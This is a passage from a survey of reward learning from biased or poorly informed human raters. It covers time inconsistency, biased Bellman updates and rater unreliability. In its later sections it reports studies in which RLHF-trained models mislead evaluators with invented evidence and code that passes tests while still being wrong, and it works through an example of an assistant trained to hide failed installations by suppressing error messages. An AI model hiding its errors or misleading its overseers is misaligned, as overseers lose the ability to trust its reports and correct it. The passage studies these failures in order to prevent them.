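Alice is naive. At the start, the cafe is worth 24/9 = 2.67 to her and the nearer donut shop 10/5 = 2, so she sets off for the cafe. Later she is one step from the further donut shop and four from the cafe. The donut shop is now worth 5 and the cafe 4.8, so she goes to the donut shop instead. A preference for donuts would not explain her route, because she would have gone to the nearer one. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she knows that the direct route would end at the further donut shop, which is worth only 10/6 = 1.67 from the start. She takes a detour to the cafe because it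 is worth 24/11 = 2.18, more than the nearer donut shop.

The learner infers the five properties from the route. For each combination of properties, it multiplies the prior probability by the chance that a person with those properties would have taken that route. Alice's route implies that she is either naive or very noisy. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

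In another example, the same person eats at the donut shop twice and takes the detour to the cafe once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the less frequent choice can be the more likely preference. Suppose that a person who prefers donuts goes to the donut shop 90 per cent of the time in the first two situations, and takes the detour to the cafe 5 per cent of the time in the third. The chance of seeing all three routes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.041. Suppose also that one in ten people who prefer the cafe are tempted to just the right degree and take each of the observed routes 80 per cent of the time, while the other nine would never produce all three. For someone who prefers the cafe, the chance is then 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.051. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person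 prefers the cafe is 56 per cent. It rises to 76 per cent if people who prefer donuts take the detour only 2 per cent of the time.

Evans and colleagues likewise found that the probability rose above 0.59 as they made high noise less likely in the prior. Without time inconsistency, their model inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise.

They then asked people to explain the same routes. The 120 people who knew that the person had accurate beliefs, and who had seen earlier signs of a preference for the cafe, rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had neither piece of information, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most likely explanations matched theirs. For the three-route example, 54 per cent of 50 people inferred a preference for the cafe, close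 to the model's 59 per cent.

That last result is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a margin of 7 points, but this is one standard error for 27 people out of 50. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges also doesn't establish that an inference is right, because the routes were drawings and nobody had the preferences being inferred. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such models.

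*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, even with a correct model of a person's hyperbolic discounting, unlimited observations can leave their reward too ambiguous to determine what they would do if they discounted consistently. Discounting may also be the wrong explanation. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no delay, which suggests that people who look impatient may be struggling with the arithmetic.

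### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

People have many biases besides impatience. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write several of them in one framework by changing parts of the Bellman update, a standard equation for planning:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) is the total reward a person can expect from situation s onward. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward r to γ times the value of each situation s′ that could follow, where γ is a discount factor that shrinks the value because it comes later. It averages these sums using the probabilities P and keeps the highest average among the actions. A planner starts with a guess at V and repeats the update until the values stop changing.

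A rational person uses the equation as it stands. Each bias alters one part:

| Bias | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum becomes an average weighted towards better actions | With β = 1, an action better by 1 gets 73% of the weight |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities are raised to the power n and rescaled | With n = 2, an 80% chance becomes 94% |
| Optimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × value) and rescaled | With ω = 1, an even chance of an outcome better by 2 becomes 88% |
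| Prospect bias, which includes loss aversion | Rewards become logarithmic, and losses count c times as much | With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as −4.8 |
| Extremal bias | The most intense reward replaces part of the sum | A single high point can outweigh a long pleasant stretch |
| Myopia | γ is smaller, or the planner looks only h steps ahead | Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the weight of a reward 50 steps away from 61% to 0.5% |

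They also include a version of hyperbolic discounting.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, because nobody can observe a real person's true reward or choose their biases. Their first test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations gave a reward, and each reward could be one of four sizes, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each candidate.

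The score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward. A learner with no data that treats the 64 candidate rewards as equally likely has a log loss of ln 64 = 4.16. If misleading behaviour lowers the probability of the true reward to 0.1 per cent, the log loss rises to 6.9.

### The cost of the wrong model

For some biases, a learner that treated the person as Boltzmann-rational did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one example, a grid of 25 squares contains holes and two rewards. A myopic person walks to the nearby reward because the better one is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, and infers that the distant reward is not much larger.

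This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that fitting β removed most of the avoidable regret from myopic demonstrations. Chan and colleagues held β at 10, which makes the learner give every choice a lot of weight. At β = 0 the learner would keep its starting probabilities, so the best value of β can never give a worse average log loss than making no inference. Chan and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence only against Boltzmann models with a high β.

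The learner did not need an exact model of the bias to do better than the Boltzmann model. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave a much lower log loss. Assuming a related type of bias could also help. Inference was still better than with Boltzmann when the simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and the learner assumed a low γ, or the other way round. This is encouraging for developers who know roughly how people err but cannot measure by how much.

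### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

More surprisingly, a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. With 30 steps of behaviour in the random problems, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person. Optimism at ω = 3.16 was best. At that strength, if one outcome is worth 1 more than another, the person overestimates its odds relative to the other by a factor of about 24. Ghosal and colleagues had found that no value of β could account for strong optimism, so the same bias can be very damaging to a learner that lacks the right model.

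The next best were Boltzmann noise with β = 10 and the control bias with n = 0.1. Setting n below 1 reverses the illusion of control, so a person treats an 80 per cent chance as about 53 per cent. These comparisons used the most helpful strength of each bias, but many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

The explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

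I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals ln N when N possibilities are equally likely. Behaviour is informative when different rewards lead to different behaviour. Rational people often behave identically under many rewards, because the same action is best under all of them.

Boltzmann noise helps because a learner can infer the size of the reward gap from the error rate, which is also why Barnett and colleagues sometimes ask a less rational teacher. Chan and colleagues prove an extreme case, in which one action always gives 0 and another gives a positive whole number that depends on the person's reward function. A rational person always takes the second action, so their choices give no information about its value, however many values are possible. The value can be identified exactly from the full pattern of a Boltzmann person's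 choices.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of each choice, which may require a lot of data. With β = 1, to distinguish a reward of 9 from a reward of 10, the learner would have to tell one error in about 8,100 choices from one in about 22,000.

In the grid, a rational person takes the long way around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so an observer can infer that reward's value from their route. The prospect bias probably failed to help because it changes only how large the rewards seem. Someone with this bias still plans perfectly for the altered rewards, and the logarithm makes large rewards harder to tell apart.

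A simulated driving task gave the same result for myopia. The driver wants to merge between two slower cars and has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much weight they put on keeping up speed. The learner knows how many steps ahead the driver plans and has to infer which reward the driver has.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward | Information gained |
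|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.004 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the learner could infer little about which reward they had. Those who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed. The figures in the last column match the information that two distinguishable behaviours should provide. If two of the four rewards lead to overtaking, observing the behaviour provides ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information. If only one reward leads to behaviour different from the other three, it provides 0.56 nats.

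A more practical method, which estimates a single best reward, also worked better with short-sighted drivers. The cosine similarity between its estimated weights and the true ones (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.999 for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.350 for those who planned seven. However, the researchers started the search from the true weights, which may have inflated these scores.

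Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot knew how myopic they were, because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it. An approximate model can limit the damage but may not provide the extra information a bias can offer.

### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

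People may also plan well for a world that works differently from the real one. Someone who underestimates how icy a road is will brake too late, and a learner that assumes they understood the conditions may conclude that they like driving dangerously. In the Bellman update, such a person has the wrong probabilities P. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate these mistaken probabilities, which they call the person's internal dynamics, in three steps:

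1. The person performs several tasks whose rewards the learner already knows.
2. The learner looks for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal.
3. The learner uses those dynamics to interpret the person's behaviour on a task whose reward it does not know.

The first step needs more than one task, because with a single target, a learner could explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to that target.

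In one simulation, a person moved around a 49-square grid with false beliefs about what the four buttons did, so they might press a button expecting to move left and move down instead. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong reward from these failed attempts, but it recovered an accurate reward when given the dynamics from the second step. A method that estimated the reward and the dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than the three-step method, so the tasks with known rewards helped.

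Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. To help them, the learner worked out where each keypress would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

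This is good evidence that the model helps people play, but weaker evidence that they held a false belief. A player who knows the true speed but cannot press the keys fast enough would also act as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could help either kind of player. The researchers tested reward learning only in simulation.

Drivers may also have an incomplete picture of the road because they ignore part of it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who planned as if ice on the road were not there. They then fitted a standard model that assumed full attention to the resulting routes. Even with an adjustable amount of noise, discount rate and extra reward for driving on ice, the model could not reproduce the behaviour. Its routes were more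 erratic, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly crossed one of two patches of ice, whereas the simulated drivers had crossed each about equally often. In a simulator with real traffic scenes, a model of attention recovered the drivers' biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving, but it was given their reward in advance.

### Evidence from real people

Experiments with real people have mostly measured how well a model predicts actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model combines several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, weighting each according to the situation. It correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in crossing and 71.8 per cent in overtaking, compared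 with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

The inferred reward changed much less. Its correlation with the standard method's reward was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Rewards from two training runs of the same method had correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking, so the choice of model made little more difference than retraining did for overtaking. Without the participants' true rewards, we cannot tell whether the change was an improvement. Better prediction does not show that it was, because a system that copied people's actions without learning any reward predicted them best, with 68.9 per cent correct for crossing and 79.4 per cent for overtaking.

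It is also uncertain how far these results apply to raters, who can compare finished answers without planning anything. Optimism could still matter when a rater judges a proposed plan by its likely results. Horter and colleagues studied biased comparisons, but they simulated the biased labels. None of these experiments therefore tests whether modelling a specific bias recovers a more accurate reward from real people's ratings.

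## Modelling what the overseer does not know

Raters who cannot tell whether an answer is correct usually have to label it anyway. They tend to judge it by surface cues, such as a confident tone or fluent writing, so the label reflects the answer's style and gives no information about its correctness. A learner can still make good use of these labels if it can identify them.

### How raters judge what they cannot check

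Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how an answer's tone affects the number of factual errors raters notice. They gave several language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who could look facts up online, then marked the errors they found. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

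| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Judging by the crowdworkers' marks, the authoritative answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught little more than half of the errors in cautious answers and about a tenth of those in authoritative ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, but the gap is large.

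Most of the raters were paying attention. In an earlier round, the researchers included answers to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the genuine answer over 97 per cent of the time. They also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their bad overall impression of these answers seems to have influenced their ratings of factuality, which was harder to check.

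Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. Judging by the rates of pay, a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for several kinds of error in a pair of answers, which left little time to look anything up. What raters were paying attention to also mattered. Their overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when they had just checked for those errors than when they had judged only overall quality.

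Training can make the cues more misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a language model's work from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

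| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong work that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

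Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. In the first row, their judgments became less accurate than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably made the other models more misleading.

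The programming result is better evidence about ignorance, because those evaluators could inspect the whole program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), too many for most people to read in three minutes, so part of the problem was that evaluators had not read the whole passage. But the programming reward only imitated how people check code, and the increase in evaluators' errors was only just significant (p = 0.049). Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

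Experts are not always reliable either. *All that Glitters*, by Hardy, found very low reliability among expert raters of classroom teaching. Some AI models performed better than people at this rating task by standard measures, but methods that allowed for the unreliable labels revealed important flaws in the models. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested training with unreliable supervision from small language models and people short of time in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They favour improving the labels over optimising on the preferences as given.

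### Reliability that depends on the question

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes modelling the annotators' knowledge and judgement explicitly. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a person's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The abstract doesn't give the formula or the size of this improvement.

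One simple adjustment of this kind gives each comparison its own β, as Horter and colleagues did, but bases it on how well the person could judge that comparison. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), a related 2025 method by Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the reward model's training accordingly.

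A person's reliability can also vary between parts of a task, which a single score per rater misses. *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, an early model of this variation, learns the true labels together with each annotator's areas of knowledge. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied the same problem in reward learning in *The Expertise Problem*. Each of their four simulated teachers specialises in a region of situations where β is high, and β falls with distance from that region. Some comparisons lie outside every teacher's speciality.

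They tested PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains a simulated robot and a reward model together from comparisons. The reward model consists of several neural networks, and standard PEBBLE asks about pairs of clips on which the networks disagree. The researchers compared asking a random teacher with asking the one whose β was highest for that pair. They also tried choosing pairs of similar clips, which are less likely to span different specialities, and combining similarity with disagreement. The table shows the average final score over five runs.

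| Teacher | Pairs chosen for | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 | 259 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 | 890 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 | 950 |
| Highest β | Both | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the most expert teacher clearly helped with walking. The evidence for pole balancing is weaker because the standard deviation was over 330 for both ways of choosing the teacher. Similar clips on their own worked badly for pole balancing, possibly because comparing two nearly identical clips reveals little.

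The main limitation is that the algorithm was given each teacher's true β, which real people cannot supply. Barnett and colleagues also showed that the most rational teacher is not always the most informative. A later paper, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), lets the learner infer what its teachers are like while it decides when to ask and whom to ask.

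The simulated teachers also erred in a fairly harmless way, choosing more randomly the further a comparison was from their speciality. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment instead trusted responses more when they sounded authoritative, which biases the labels in one direction.

### Recovering the value of correctness

The earlier example, with a correct but plain answer A and a wrong but polished answer B, shows what a learner can gain from knowing which comparisons the overseer could judge. Suppose there are many such pairs, and raters can tell which answer is correct in 30 per cent of them. The other 70 per cent are too hard, so raters go by polish alone.

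The weights w₁ and w₂ are the values of correctness and polish, respectively. On the easy pairs, the correct answer wins 73.1 per cent of the time, so w₁ − w₂ = 1. On the hard pairs, it wins 26.9 per cent of the time, so −w₂ = −1. These equations give the true weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1.

The result depends on how the learner treats the hard pairs:

| Treatment of the hard pairs | Estimated gap, A minus B | Separate weights |
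|---|---|---|
| Same as the easy pairs | −0.37 | Unknown |
| Less reliable (β = 0.2) | 0.46 | Unknown |
| Ignored (β = 0) | 1 | Unknown |
| Judged on polish alone | 1 | 2 and 1 |

As in Horter and colleagues' method, a low β helps here because it applies only to the less reliable labels. Any β below about 0.43 on the hard pairs puts A first. Ignoring the hard pairs gives the correct gap but does not determine how much of it comes from correctness and how much from polish. The last treatment separates the two because it uses the hard pairs as evidence about polish. This amounts to setting β to zero for correctness only, much as Merker and colleagues did for features a demonstrator had neglected.

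If the data do not show which pairs were hard, the learner has only the overall rate at which the correct answer wins, which is 40.8 per cent. That rate fits the true weights if 30 per cent of the pairs are easy. It also fits weights of 1.19 and 1 if half of the pairs are easy, and weights of 0.41 and 0.5 if 30 per cent are easy. With weights of 0.41 and 0.5, B is the better answer.

Other kinds of pair help less than one might expect. Suppose the data also include equal numbers of two further kinds:

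- two correct answers, one of them more polished, where the polished one wins 73 per cent of the time
- a correct, polished answer against a wrong, plain one, where the first wins 80 per cent of the time if raters can again judge 30 per cent of the pairs

A Bradley-Terry learner that assumes raters could judge everything estimates weights of about 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for polish. Its predictions are within 2 percentage points of all three observed shares, so showing that the model is wrong would take thousands of labels of each kind. A learner that assumed the right mixture of easy and hard pairs could recover the true weights from these small discrepancies, but other departures from the Bradley-Terry formula could produce discrepancies of the same size.

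Partial knowledge is useful if it is accurate enough. Suppose the learner has only the A and B pairs, and classifies both easy and hard ones correctly 80 per cent of the time. If it treats these classifications as correct, it estimates 1.03 for correctness and 0.78 for polish, and so still ranks A above B. At 70 per cent accuracy the two estimates are equal, and below that it ranks B above A.

The recovery also assumes that raters who cannot judge correctness ignore it. They may instead take polish as a sign of correctness, which would fit Hosking and colleagues' results. If they think a polished answer has a 70 per cent chance of being correct and a plain one 40 per cent, polish appears to be worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 more on hard pairs. The learner then estimates weights of 2.6 for correctness and 1.6 for polish. It still ranks A above B by the correct gap of 1, but it overvalues polish relative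 to anything else in the reward, such as brevity.

### Finding out what an overseer knows

Developers can test raters on questions with known answers, one subject at a time, but a precise estimate takes many questions. With 20 questions in a subject, the margin of error for a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time is about 20 percentage points either way. The test also has to measure the right ability. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study passed a check 97 per cent of the time, but the check showed only that they were reading the answers.

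Test results can go out of date as the model gets better at persuading people. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators' error rate was 31 per cent on the starting model's work but 46 per cent on the trained model's work. A learner that kept using the first figure would give too much weight to the later labels. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests during training, using the current model's output.

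Asking raters how confident they are takes less work. Their answers seem to contain some information, since dropping the least confident pairs produced part of the improvement in Huang and colleagues' experiment. But raters may be confident because the model has persuaded them. In the reading task, RLHF increased the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved with 100 per cent confidence.

Payment can also distort stated confidence. In the programming task, evaluators who claimed full confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75 per cent confidence, they earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and at 50 per cent they earned $2 either way. Someone with no idea whether the program worked would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75 per cent confidence and $2 by honestly answering 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged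 answers of 50 per cent, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. A developer who wants honest probabilities needs a proper scoring rule, which pays people most on average when they report what they believe.

Response time takes no extra effort to collect, but it measures how easily a rater reached a decision rather than what they based it on. In the example, raters who know which answer is correct see a gap of 1 in favour of A, and those who don't know see one of the same size in favour of B. If evidence builds up at a rate equal to the size of the apparent gap, both groups take the same time on average. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators spent an average of 540 seconds on the starting model's programs and 558 seconds on the trained model's, a small change compared with the increase in their errors.

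A model could also estimate how hard each item is for people, but if it does this by reading the item, it may confuse what is hard for people with what is hard for itself. A language model can read in seconds a long passage that a person could not finish in three minutes. Estimates based on the raters' own labels, such as those of Han and colleagues, can make an item look easy when the raters share a blind spot. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this good, but raters in their second experiment missed most of the factual errors.

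Some methods try to learn how reliable comparisons are from the labels themselves. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) gives each annotator several flip rates, chooses among them based on how the two options differ, and fits them all with expectation-maximisation. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight, the probability that its label matches the true preference, whereas Crowd-BT has one such probability for each rater.

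With so many free weights, the labels alone cannot determine the reward, so this method assumes that most comparisons are reliable. That assumption fails for pairs like A and B, where 59 per cent of the labels favour the wrong answer. A learner looking for a minority of labels that do not fit would tend to discount the votes for the correct answer, most of which came from raters who could judge it.

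Labels from a trusted source can help avoid this. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Pavel Czempin and others that learns how each annotator's β varies with the situation. The method uses a trusted subset of the data to choose between versions of the trained model.

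## Modelling what the overseer sees and believes

The raters who rewarded the simulated robot hand understood the question but mistook a hand in front of a ball for one holding it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Another remedy is to leave the raters' view unchanged and interpret their approval differently. If the learner accounted for the raters' belief that they were watching a grasp, it could infer that they value grasping rather than a hand in front of a ball.

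### Choosing by believed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this idea into a formal model. The system's behaviour is a sequence of situations s, and its return G(s) is the total reward it earns. The overseer sees only an observation o, such as a video from one angle or a log file. From this they form a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced the observation. They value the observation at its average return under that belief, and choose between observations as in the Boltzmann model:

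believed return of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all s

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × (believed return of o − believed return of o′))

Standard RLHF assumes that the overseer saw everything. So if the same behaviour always produces the same observation, a standard learner with unlimited comparisons will assign each behaviour the return the overseer believes it earned instead of its true return. The trained system then maximises how good its behaviour looks to the overseer. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

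In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that depends on it. The overseer reads only the log. After installing the driver, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with error messages switched off. The driver adds 1 to the reward and CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

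A success appears in the log whether or not error messages are on. A normal failure leaves an error message and has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure has a return of −5, but its log mentions only the driver, just like the log of an assistant that stopped. Suppose the overseer sees this log and thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. Stopping has a return of 1, so the overseer believes the expected return is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. With β = 1, the overseer prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent if they had full information.

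The table gives the average returns over successes and failures:

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries with error messages off | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors. A more suspicious overseer would prevent this. With these rewards, the overseer expects the highest return from the normal installation if they think a log mentioning only the driver is more than 83 per cent likely to conceal a failure.

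### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe the damage using two quantities. The overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way. They then define two faults, both relative to the policy with the highest true return:

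- *Deceptive inflation* is a higher average overestimation error together with a higher believed return.
- *Overjustification* is a lower average underestimation error together with a lower true return.

Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the normal installation. The definition does not require the system to intend to deceive.

Overjustification means giving the overseer accurate information at too high a cost. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. It also occurs in the CUDA example if the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and the overseer is 90 per cent sure that a log mentioning only the driver conceals a failure:

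| After installing the driver, the assistant | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA normally | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries with error messages off | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The assistant's best choice is to stop, but to this overseer stopping looks like hiding an error. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows the overseer that the assistant hid nothing.

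Telling overseers to be more or less suspicious cannot solve this version of the problem. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but standard RLHF does not select it at any level of suspicion. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while installing with error messages off produces that log only when the installation fails and a success message otherwise, so installing always looks better to the overseer.

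Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look the best. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. The result follows from the definitions, because the believed return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the believed return and lowers the true one, so this difference grows. It can grow only if the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls.

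### When a known belief model is enough

A learner that knows the overseer's beliefs can look for a reward function that, given those beliefs, would lead to the recorded choices. Whether it finds the right one depends on which outcomes the overseer confuses.

In another example from the same paper, the assistant installs Python and can then add NumPy, a numerical library. If NumPy installs successfully, the log shows no message about it unless the assistant uses a verbose setting, whose long output the overseer dislikes. So if only Python appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped there or installed NumPy quietly. Suppose an overseer who sees this log is 90 per cent sure that NumPy was installed, and an attempt to install it succeeds half the time. Standard RLHF then trains the assistant to stop after Python, because the overseer will probably give it credit for installing NumPy too.

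A learner that knows about the 90 per cent can work out the true rewards from the other logs:

1. The overseer compares an empty log, from an assistant that did nothing, with the log of a failed attempt to install NumPy without Python. Neither log is ambiguous, and their comparisons show that a failure costs 1.
2. Stopping after Python must then be worth 1 more than failing after Python.
3. Other comparisons put the ambiguous log 5.5 above a failure after Python. Since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5, a quiet installation is worth 6 more than a failure.

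The learner now knows that installing NumPy quietly is worth 5 more than stopping, although the overseer can never tell the two apart.

The same approach fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log with error messages on or off, and no other log shows how much the overseer values each kind of success. If the overseer thinks the two kinds are equally likely, their choices show only that the two returns average 11. The true returns are both 11, but a return of 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with messages off would fit the choices equally well. If installation succeeds half the time, a learner that adopted the incorrect returns would estimate an average return of 8 for switching messages off and −1.5 for installing normally, so it would again train the assistant to hide errors.

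Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and give a formula for it:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

The operation Γ turns a reward function into returns, and B turns returns into the overseer's believed returns. The set im Γ contains every change to the returns that some reward function could produce. The set ker B contains every change that averages to zero under the overseer's beliefs for every observation, so these changes don't affect the overseer's choices. If the two sets share only the zero change, unlimited comparisons determine the returns up to an added constant, which does not affect the best policy. Otherwise, no amount of comparison data can determine the returns to that extent.

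The researchers checked these results with a simulated overseer in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF never learned the best policy. A learner that knew the overseer's beliefs found it in three of the four versions, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. The learner also received the overseer's exact choice probabilities, so the experiment confirms the calculations but gives no evidence about real people. Knowing the overseer's beliefs may not help when ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a reward function that fits the feedback leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

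Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How accurate the assumed beliefs must be depends on the case. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumes 85 per cent instead of 90 estimates the value of a quiet installation over a failure at 6.3 instead of 6. If the overseer thought a quiet installation only 10 per cent likely, they would value the ambiguous log at 1.5 above a failure, and a learner that assumed 5 per cent would estimate the value of a quiet installation at 11 instead of 6. The assumed belief is off by 5 percentage points both times, but the overseer's feedback contains much less information about an outcome they consider unlikely.

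Random noise in what the overseer sees is less of a problem than information that is always missing. If a camera sometimes randomly confuses one situation with another, comparisons can still determine the returns, even if the learner doesn't know what the overseer saw each time. This result assumes that the noise does not erase the differences between situations altogether, that the learner knows the noise's probabilities, and that the overseer accounts for the noise with perfect reasoning. The learner can then work backwards from a known error process, as it can with random label flips.

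### Beliefs about features

The main practical difficulty is B itself. It contains a probability for every possible sequence of events given every possible observation, and nobody reading a log thinks in this way. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are the properties of behaviour that the overseer cares about. Each feature i has an actual strength λᵢ in the behaviour, a strength εᵢ that the overseer believes it has, and a reward wᵢ:

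true return = Σ λᵢ × wᵢ

overseer's score = Σ εᵢ × wᵢ

For simplicity, their main analysis assumes that overseers can state the score directly instead of comparing two options.

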